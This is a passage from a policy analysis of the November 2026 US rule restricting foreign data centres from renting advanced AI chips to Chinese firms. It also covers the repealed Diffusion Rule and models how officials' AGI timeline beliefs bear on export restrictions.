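In March the entry disappeared from the review office's website without explanation. An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got past an early stage, and Tom's Hardware suspected disagreement within the government. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was considering how to formalise its approach in the Middle East, but ruled out a return to the Diffusion Rule's framework. The draft did not sort countries into tiers, but it would still have made buyers in friendly countries ask the US government for permission, which was much of what companies had disliked about the old rule.

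### Renting instead of buying

BIS's replacement, released on 16 November 2026, dealt with a different problem: Chinese companies were renting American chips in other countries. An article in the National Law Review (2026) links this practice to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which regularly appeared in lists of the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but the article notes that there was little need for smuggling when renting appeared to be lawful.

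It appeared lawful because BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives only the results of a calculation, and no hardware, software or technology crosses a border.

In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called its control on remote access a "logical extension" of the existing ban on unlicensed sales to Chinese companies. It argued that rented computing power could help them train or run models for developing weapons, conducting cyber-espionage, stealing algorithms or spreading disinformation. Unlike the agency's narrow warning of May 2025, the new control covers all purposes except those the agency specifically exempts.

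### How the data-centre control works

The control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including in countries such as Norway and Japan. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. CyberScoop's report by Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly describes the control as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, rather than those serving companies from them.

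Suppose a Norwegian company wants 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so Nvidia or the server maker needs a licence before shipping. If the company plans to rent Alibaba only 700, the total is 11.1 million and nobody needs a licence. But if it later offers Alibaba 300 more, the company must itself apply to BIS for a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country even though no chip has moved.

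BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the results of the data centre's own checks on its clients, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight explains that the control also covers access through intermediaries. If a start-up in Singapore rents the Norwegian chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that counts as access for the Chinese company.

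Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies on time but hears nothing before the deadline, or listed the factors it will consider in case-by-case reviews.

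This case-by-case review makes the control less strict than it first appears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the aim as aligning the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, but the two still differ. BIS presumes that it will refuse when a Chinese company wants to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it will consider the application on its merits when the company wants to rent the same chips in Norway. Officials may refuse nearly all rental applications, but they have not committed to doing so.

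A Chinese company can also rent chips inside the United States. The National Law Review article notes that the new control does not apply to these chips because they have not been exported. American officials can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, Malaysia.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on online shops and social media. BIS judged that these do not pose the same threat. The data centre must use the chips only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the definition excludes any system that generates new content. A Chinese video company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Norway to choose which clips its users see, but it would lose the exemption if it used the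 same chips overnight to train a chatbot.

### The threshold in chips

TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 chips, and VOA put it at about 330. Both figures are right because they refer to different chips. The National Law Review article converted the threshold for several products.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
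| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

TechCrunch counted H100s or H200s, and VOA's figure matches the B200. The number of chips that fit under the limit will keep falling as Nvidia releases faster ones, unless BIS raises the limit.

The threshold is small by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In 90 days they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴, a fortieth of that threshold. They would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the power at which BIS had advised extra scrutiny in May 2025. BIS still calls this volume "significant". A low limit makes more sense as a control on running models than on training them, since a few hundred chips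 can serve many users. It also makes it harder for a Chinese company to build up a large total from small rentals.

The controls still leave a gap because BIS adds up access only across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as a single system. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on them, but it could run finished models or carry out many separate experiments.

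The 12 million figure is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's yearly low-volume limit of 26.9 million TPP, but the two limits count different things. The old one counted every chip a company bought, whoever used it, while the new one counts only the computing power that Chinese and other D:5 customers can use. A Polish data centre with 50,000 H100s and no such customers therefore stays at zero. This difference casts doubt on WilmerHale's conclusion that more companies will probably cross the new threshold than would have crossed the old one.

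### Five countries and the UAE

BIS added a second requirement, which applies to all customers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. It already required licences for about 40 countries, so the total is now about 45. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

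A hospital in São Paulo that wants 50 H100s for its own research therefore needs a licence, even if it has no connection to China. Under the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, it would have needed only a certificate. BIS removed that exception along with the rest of the rule and did not create a similar one for the five countries.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their foreign subsidiaries, don't need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports about the products. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions that Trump had recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it was unclear what he intended.

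BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Commerce Department had condemned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 for downgrading dozens of countries, but eighteen months later it was threatening to downgrade some countries for tolerating evasion.

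BIS treats the UAE more favourably than the five. Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the destinations with a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 explains that the rule preserves the favourable status BIS gave the country in July 2026, when it amended its country groups. Both accounts can be true, because the UAE already needed licences under the older controls and BIS has apparently written it a separate requirement with easier terms. BIS presumes that it will approve applications, and exporters need no licence if the recipient and every user are on a list of companies it has already approved.

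### What BIS removed and what it kept

In the rule's summary, BIS presents the repeal of the Diffusion Rule as a formality. It states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the changes complete the rescission it announced in May 2025. The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement, the country quotas, the low-volume exception and the authorisations for large data centres.

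BIS also ended the control on the weights of advanced closed models. An American developer can now store such weights on a server in Jakarta without the licence that the Diffusion Rule would have required. But if the developer wants to own the server, its supplier has to report the chips to BIS every month. The administration chose to control computing power and not models, with one partial exception. By Holland & Knight's account, a data centre can trigger the new control if one of its customers uses rented chips to provide models to Chinese companies. A foreign start-up that sells chatbot access in China from a data centre in Norway might therefore trigger the control for that data centre, even though no law stops the start-up from carrying the weights abroad.

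According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exception and its broad claim of jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. Without that claim, BIS would find it much harder to control a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Norway.

BIS also tightened its rules for factories. A Chinese company might design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, as Huawei had done in Taiwan. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The new rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from one of the listed countries. It also requires a licence worldwide for covered chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for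 companies in Israel, which cannot qualify as authorised designers because of their location and so must already have BIS's individual approval.

### Whether this is "AI Diffusion 2.0"

The table compares the three instruments, using press accounts for the withdrawn draft.

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Draft, early 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Exporters to every country, with exemptions for the first tier and small orders | Exporters to foreign buyers, with quick approval for small orders | Exporters to about 45 countries, and to foreign data centres anywhere that serve D:5 customers above the threshold |
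| What triggers it | Destination and quantity | Size of the planned installation | Who uses the chips, or the destination if it is one of the 45 |
| How it sorts partners | Three published tiers | By size, with government negotiations for the largest | Most need no licence, five are diversion risks, and the UAE has its own terms |
| Limits on quantity | Quotas for countries and allowances for companies | None reported | None for countries |
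| Closed model weights | Controlled | Not reported | Not controlled |
| Outcome | Never enforced | Withdrawn in March 2026 | In force from 19 November 2026 |

A Legal 500 headline used the name "AI Diffusion 2.0", which suits the new rule's reach and paperwork. BIS again claims some control over data centres in every country, expects sellers to investigate buyers they have never met, and treats some friendly countries better than others. Thailand and Brazil, both official "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, now have a worse status than Portugal or India. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of these controls under Trump so far and warns that repealing the Diffusion Rule "does not mean broad deregulation".

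Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) supports the opposite reading. It emphasises that the data-centre licence depends on the end customer and that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips. On this view, BIS has stopped rationing chips to allies and is targeting only the Chinese companies that rent from their data centres.

The difference is easiest to see with four buyers who each want 5,000 H100s, about a tenth of the old standard country quota.

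| Buyer | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company with no Chinese customers | Licence or national authorisation | No licence |
| German company that will rent 1,000 to Alibaba | No licence once it had certified its use | Licence |
| Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Licence or national authorisation | Licence |
| Microsoft in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | Licence or universal authorisation | No licence, but monthly reports |

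The Polish company gains most, which addresses the European complaint of January 2025. The German company loses a freedom it would have kept under the Diffusion Rule, because Germany's place in the first tier no longer helps it. These two cases fit Katten's description well, but the Malaysian company's does not, because it needs a licence whoever its customers are. BIS would justify this by pointing to smuggling, and a seller cannot always tell an honest Malaysian buyer from a front for a Chinese one. But the Biden administration gave much the same reason for its worldwide licence requirement.

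The label "Diffusion 2.0" therefore fits what happened to five countries but is misleading for most of the world. BIS has not replaced the old quotas, so Malaysia could build up a million H100s if Washington approved the licences. The label would become more accurate if the Secretary of Commerce used the power to add countries to expand the list from five to 50.

### The Treasury, the National Security Council and Megaspeed

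BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign and military policy. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

There was disagreement about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, who once ran Megaspeed, led to his resignation the week before the rule came out. Johnson cites reports that she had helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

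Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the same week that his department had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. He said the State and War departments and the trade representative's office agreed, but the decision belonged to Commerce. Trump told reporters on 16 November that there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and that he understood both. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China.

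The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record in a joint statement that evening, saying that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its sites with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said the scandal had driven the new rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, likewise called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The timing supports them, because BIS released the rule days after the resignation, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. That was an awkward moment to announce new restrictions on China unless pressure at home made waiting worse.

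The affair is less convincing as an explanation of the rule's contents. Officials are unlikely to have written a 132-page regulation in a week, and lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access since BIS dropped the old one. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the subject in January. The scandal more likely let the Treasury and the National Security Council publish something they already wanted, despite any remaining reluctance at Commerce. It also involved both smuggling chips to China and renting them out. Smuggling was already illegal, so the rule changes only the status of Megaspeed's rental business, which many lawyers had thought was allowed.

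### Doubts about legal authority

BIS now says some of this renting was never allowed. Since October 2023, its regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the new preamble, BIS claims that these words always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company indirectly bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

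The National Law Review article mocks the idea that the prohibition had always existed unnoticed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable". BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 weakens its case, as does its much narrower policy statement of May 2025. That statement didn't say that any data centre working mainly for Chinese customers already needed a licence, though it was the obvious place to say so if BIS believed it. BIS can reply that its old advice concerned cloud services in general, while the 2023 rule dealt specifically with advanced chips.

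The new control may go beyond BIS's legal authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When Nvidia ships chips to Norway, BIS can make the sale depend on what the buyer will do with them, as it has long done with other products. The harder case is a Norwegian company that already owns its chips and signs a new contract with Alibaba. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has clearly given BIS authority over such a service by a foreign company, and notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition existing data centres would violate by carrying on without a licence. This may be why BIS threatened future export restrictions, since it can refuse to let a company have more chips without proving that the company broke the law.

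BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend the agency's powers to cloud services. The House passed it, but it has not become law. BIS's support for the bill makes it easier for opponents to argue that the agency did not already have this power, though BIS might answer that it only wanted to remove any doubt.

BIS also used the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment period before the rule took effect. Johnson cites a think tank's view that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. But BIS had issued the Diffusion Rule the same way, so we can infer little from the procedure about how urgent officials thought the matter was. Companies must already comply with the new rule and can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

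### Reactions abroad

The next day, Guo Jiakun, the spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's technology cooperation with other countries. He also said the controls broke understandings between the two governments, and he promised "necessary measures" in response. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

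Trump's first stop in Asia was a summit in Manila with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Singapore and Malaysia had begun to act before BIS named them. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures could reveal whether a data centre has bought more chips than it has the power to run, but not who is renting the chips in use.

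## Whether the argument about time was abandoned, kept or inverted

When BIS presented the November 2026 rule, it explained why Chinese companies should not rent American computing power freely. It did not estimate how soon AI might transform economic and military power, although the critical-window argument depends on that estimate. Trump and his advisers discussed the pace of AI mostly outside the texts that changed export policy.

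### What officials said about the arrival of AGI

Sacks made the fullest statement on 9 August 2025, 17 days after the White House published the Action Plan. He wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his reasons for thinking the opposite was happening. The best models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought could not happen if one of them had taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics.

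These observations show that no company had achieved a rapid take-off by August 2025, but they are weaker evidence about later years. Sacks conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five large American companies were competing at the frontier and none dominated.

Sacks rejected a sudden jump, but his account still allows for transformative AI within years. It would be accurate even if five companies, through steady improvements and a few months apart, had built AI that could do most office work by 2029. His post more seriously weakens the premise that a lead has lasting effects, because a company that is overtaken every few months has no lasting lead. But he was comparing American companies, all of which could buy Nvidia's best chips, so their closeness is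 poor evidence of how close a country without those chips could stay.

Gradual progress may even make computing power more important. If a model could improve itself to superhuman ability in a week, its developer might need only one very large cluster for that week. But if the benefits come from running millions of copies of good models over many years, a country needs a great many chips throughout that time.

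Sacks was still worried about the race after he rejected the idea of a take-off. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. By June, Fortune was describing him as the former AI czar.

Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan with him, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he spoke about economic growth, scientific discovery and American competitiveness, and urged governments not to create international bodies that might constrain innovation. None of these points depends on when AGI arrives.

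Trump's policy became more cautious in 2026. In June he signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that the vetting was voluntary, and that Trump had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) still refers to "our global AI dominance".

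BIS gave two reasons for keeping foreign clusters a year behind the frontier. The vetting order resembles the more modest one, which was to give governments time to understand each generation of models. That reason doesn't depend on believing that a decisive moment is near.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A technology investor had led this work in 2025. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House had come to see AI more as a security problem, but it does not show when Trump expected AGI.

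### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Laws keep the old term, and agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued.

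A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a theoretical machine that surpasses people in every field, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A reader who knows this meaning could easily think the order announced that such machines had arrived or soon would.

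The order's definition rules that out as a matter of law. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new term "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what federal law already called artificial intelligence, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. The term therefore covers spam filters. It also covers video recommendation systems, which BIS exempted from its November rule.

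*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would prohibit by their abilities. It covers systems that match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Applying it would require judgments that Trump's definition does not. Officials would have to judge how capable a system is. They would also have to consider how soon developers might build a prohibited one, because the bill would make preventing that an aim of American policy worldwide, with export controls as one of the tools.

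The order's purpose clause is more ambitious. In it, Trump wrote that frontier systems already did much more than automate parts of human intelligence, and that as they improved they "increasingly represent" a new era. He told reporters that people were calling the technology "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Business Today. These claims support the part of the first premise about the size of the change. He gave no date or level of ability at which the new era would be complete, and National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) interprets the clause as a description of today's frontier systems.

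Public opinion explains the new name, "super intelligence", better than any forecast does. Hindustan Times presents the change as an attempt to improve AI's reputation, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY" if they kept using the old name, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new name mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) linked the campaign to the discontent with AI that voters had shown in the midterm elections.

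Trump's chip policy also fits this explanation. If he had believed that machines surpassing human ability were arriving in September 2026, he would have had the strongest reason to deny China computing power. Yet in November he was still defending sales of older Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. BIS did restrict remote access that month, but lawyers had expected such a rule since 2025.

The name "Super Intelligence" could later come to imply a forecast. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the term that reflects the abilities described in the purpose clause. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not specify whether the White House will publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. If Congress set an ability threshold, officials would have to decide which systems met it.

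Until then, anyone searching government documents for signs of belief in superintelligence has to allow for the change of name. Even lawyers now apply the new term to older rules. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the Diffusion Rule's control as one on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights", although BIS created it 20 months before Trump ordered the new name.

### The four premises in five texts

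The table shows whether officials asserted, denied or omitted each premise of the critical-window argument. "Partly asserted" means they made a weaker claim of the same kind. The H200 row covers both BIS's January 2026 rule and officials' arguments for selling chips to China.

| Text | Transformative AI may come within years | A lead then has lasting effects | Computing power decides who leads | Rivals cannot replace denied chips in time |
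|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of May 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent: Kessler promised only to keep American AI from adversaries | Absent |
| AI Action Plan | Absent: "a new golden age", with no date | Partly asserted: the "largest AI ecosystem" sets global standards | Partly asserted: computing power is essential to growth and new military capabilities | Absent |
| Executive Order 14320 | Absent: AI matters "for decades to come" | Partly asserted: worldwide adoption will "secure our continued technological dominance" | Absent: chips are part of one layer in five | Absent |
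| H200 rationale | Absent | Absent | Partly asserted: China's computing capabilities must not exceed America's | Denied for weaker chips: "one step ahead of what they can build" |
| Rule of November 2026 | Absent | Absent | Partly asserted: foreign actors could use "advanced computing power" to threaten national security | Absent |

The only denial of the premise comes from Lutnick's defence of the H20 sales, and it is narrow. He did not claim that China could match Nvidia's best products, and he did not make the comparison the premise requires, between Chinese progress and the arrival of transformative AI.

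Officials still expected a lasting advantage, but from a different source. In the critical-window argument, the country with the most capable AI at one particular time gains a lasting advantage. In Executive Order 14320, as published in the Federal Register, Trump expected continued dominance to come from other countries' adoption of American technology. Adoption can happen in any year, whether or not anyone has built AGI.

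The claim about computing power survived best, though in a weaker form. According to the November rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS wanted to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power against US interests. This is a weaker claim because a government can think that chips are dangerous in the wrong hands without thinking that they determine who leads.

None of the five texts states or denies the first premise. An omission is strong evidence against a belief only if the writer would probably have mentioned it. Suppose that 80 per cent of officials who expect transformative AI soon would leave it out of an export document, compared with 95 per cent of those who do not. One omission would then lower a reader's estimate that the officials behind a document expect transformative AI soon from 50 to about 46 per cent. Both rates are assumptions, but the effect is small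 whenever most officials avoid the subject in writing. The five omissions are also not independent evidence, since many of the same people worked on several of the texts.

The Diffusion Rule is the most useful comparison, because BIS gave no date for transformative AI in its January 2025 preamble either. The missing date therefore doesn't show that the Trump administration rejected the argument, since the same reasoning would mean that the Biden administration had never accepted it.

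BIS took time into account in 2025 by estimating the size of future frontier clusters and setting its allowances about 12 months behind. It did nothing comparable after the repeal. The nearest equivalent is the condition that H200 shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, which ties China's allowance to how many H200s Americans buy rather than to how fast the best models are advancing.

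### The case that officials abandoned the argument

A government that expected a decisive moment within a few years would hardly have let its main rival apply to buy about a million H200s. American companies had built their own lead with chips of that generation. BIS also gave up its control on the weights of closed models, a control that would matter most if one of those models were about to be transformative.

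The aims of policy changed too. McGuire described the largest possible lead, while Lutnick aimed to stay one step ahead of Chinese chipmakers, which is how a company thinks about its next product. The race described in the Action Plan has no finish line. In a December 2025 order on national AI rules, Trump again promised that AI leadership would bring "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This language suits a commercial contest that continues for decades.

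The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post in a headline on Marginal Revolution, a blog he writes for. If they are right that leading models stay close in capability, having the most capable model on a given day is not worth much sacrifice. Egan sees the Action Plan as a move away from restriction, but that supports this reading only as a description of policy.

Trump's phrase "for decades to come" supports this reading less than it seems to, because the critical-window argument is that a few years will determine the decades that follow. Officials also had reasons unrelated to AGI for selling chips, including obtaining rare-earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue. They might have still believed in a critical period but traded away some of the measures that belief justified.

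### The case that they kept it

The critical-window argument is about rivals, so it does not apply to allies such as Poland. If Washington lifts quotas on its allies but keeps denying the best chips to China, it corrects the policy's target without abandoning the argument. Katten's lawyers read the November rule roughly this way, emphasising that data centres in allied countries could still buy American chips.

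BIS continued to presume refusal for sales of Blackwell chips to China and extended its controls to rented computing power, which WilmerHale described as a significant policy shift. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS even claims many of these rentals were already illegal, and so presents itself as enforcing the Biden administration's policy more thoroughly than that administration had.

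The rules for chip factories show the most direct continuity. In January 2025 BIS justified them in the Federal Register by writing that China wanted advanced chips and AI to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Morrison Foerster describes how BIS tightened these rules under Trump, when the administration could have repealed them along with the Diffusion Rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer judged the November rule to be the largest expansion of these controls under Trump.

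But all this shows that officials kept the argument's conclusion about China, which can also be reached in other ways. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for decades without expecting one short period to settle the contest. In November 2026, BIS gave reasons of this older kind, citing weapons, espionage, stolen algorithms and disinformation, and these reasons would be equally strong if transformative AI were 50 years away.

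The H200 sales are also hard to fit into this reading. Someone who accepts the critical-window argument could allow sales of outdated chips to China, but the H200 was good enough for Chinese companies to want it for training, the task their own chips do worst.

### The case that they inverted it

Sacks, Vance and the Action Plan all described a limited opportunity that America could lose if it acted too slowly and foreign customers chose Chinese technology first. This reasoning has the same structure as the critical-window argument but leads to the opposite policy.

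| Critical-window argument | Inverted argument |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI may come within years | Competitive Chinese chips may reach the world market within years |
| A lead at that time has lasting effects | Customers won before that time stay |
| Computing power decides who leads | The number of users and developers decides who leads |
| Rivals cannot replace the denied chips before then | Refused customers will turn to a Chinese supplier |
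| So restrict now, at high cost | So sell now, and accept some risk of diversion |

This reading explains why the same people could dismiss the idea of a rapid take-off and still speak urgently. It also explains the phrase "unforced error" in the Action Plan, the exports programme's help with licences and loans, and the Gulf agreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the commercial aim in view even when it tightened controls. Its press release on the November rule described the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

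Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei's production in 2030 provides a plausible timetable for the inverted argument. If early customers stay, America can win them most easily before 2030. CSET's study of the Gulf deals gives this view qualified support, since it argued that the deals could bring a lasting advantage if they had more oversight.

The administration's pace counts against this reading. Trump ordered the exports programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department named its first packages almost 16 months later. If the administration thought it had until about 2030, it had used more than a quarter of that time before it had a list to show buyers. But slow work by an agency does not prove that the president lacked urgency, and the Gulf agreements came quickly.

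The inverted argument also holds only if Huawei's progress falls within a fairly narrow range. If Huawei stays short of chips well into the 2030s, customers refused American chips will have no other supplier, and most will wait for Nvidia. If it catches up by 2028, it can offer lower prices to customers that American suppliers have only just won. No official named the year Chinese suppliers would be ready, so the inverted argument, like the original, lacks a date.

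The inverted reading best fits policy towards friendly countries, while the ban on Blackwell chips and the new rental control fit the view that officials kept the argument about time. The H200 sales also fit the inverted reading, because officials extended the reasoning about winning customers to China itself. Those sales were the clearest departure from the critical-window argument.

### A model of the decision

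A simple model shows how beliefs about time affect the decision to restrict. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives before the rival can replace the denied chips. Let *V* be the value of the extra lead that the restriction provides if that happens, and *C* the cost in lost sales and goodwill. Restriction pays if

p × V > C.

To connect *p* with timelines, suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any future year, with an average wait of *T* years. Suppose that the rival's substitutes behave in the same way, with an average wait of *S* years. The probability that transformative AI comes first is then

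p = S / (S + T).

The numbers below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Substitutes take six years on average, the extra lead is worth $300 billion and restriction costs $100 billion.

| | Short timeline (T = 3 years) | Long timeline (T = 24 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that transformative AI comes first | 67% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | $200 billion | $60 billion |
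| Cost | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Result | Gain of $100 billion | Loss of $40 billion |

With these values, restriction is the better policy for anyone who expects an average wait of less than 12 years. Two officials who agree about everything except AI progress could therefore choose opposite policies.

Sacks's argument against a take-off affects *V*, the value of an extra lead, more than *T*, the time until AGI. If leading models stay close together, an extra lead is worth less. At a value of, say, $120 billion, the expected benefit of restriction falls to $80 billion even on the short timeline, and restriction costs more than that. So an official could expect AGI in three years and still oppose the Diffusion Rule.

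Lock-in adds a further cost. If the substitutes arrive first, customers who left during the restriction may not return. Call this lasting loss *L*. Because it occurs only when transformative AI does not come first, the condition becomes

p × V > C + (1 − p) × L.

If *V* is again $300 billion and *L* is $150 billion, the expected loss from lock-in on the short timeline is $50 billion, which reduces the gain from restriction to $50 billion. On the long timeline, the expected loss from lock-in is $120 billion, which raises the total loss from $40 billion to $160 billion. The longest average wait at which restriction produces a net gain falls from 12 years to just under five.

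Restriction may also make the substitutes arrive sooner, as defenders of the chip sales claim, because it gives the rival's chipmakers more customers. If it cut the average wait for them from six years to four, *p* on the short timeline would fall to 57 per cent and the gain to about $7 billion. But Huawei is held back more by shortages of memory and equipment than by a lack of customers, so the real effect is probably smaller.

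The model unrealistically treats every year alike. Epoch's forecasts suggest that Chinese substitutes are much less likely in the next two years than around 2030. For someone who expects advanced AI soon, this raises *p* and strengthens the case for restriction.

The benefits and costs of restriction also differ from country to country, so it is hard to infer from export policy what officials believe about AGI. Restricting exports to Poland offends an ally and protects little beyond the few chips that smugglers might divert. If the extra lead were worth $5 billion and restriction cost $10 billion, restriction would not be worthwhile even if transformative AI were certain to come first. So an official who expected AGI very soon could still have repealed Poland's quota.

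In China the benefit is much larger. If *V* is $300 billion and *C* only $20 billion, then, leaving lock-in aside, restriction is worthwhile when *p* is above about 7 per cent, which allows an average wait for AGI of up to 84 years. An official who thinks AGI is 50 years away could still support the ban on Blackwell chips.

If the $150 billion loss from lock-in in China is included, restriction is worthwhile only if the average wait is less than about ten years. Two officials who both expect transformative AI in 15 years would therefore disagree about selling H200s if only one of them believed in lock-in. But the loss should include only customers whom American restrictions drive away. Beijing was already steering companies towards Chinese processors, so many customers would have moved to Huawei whatever the United States did.
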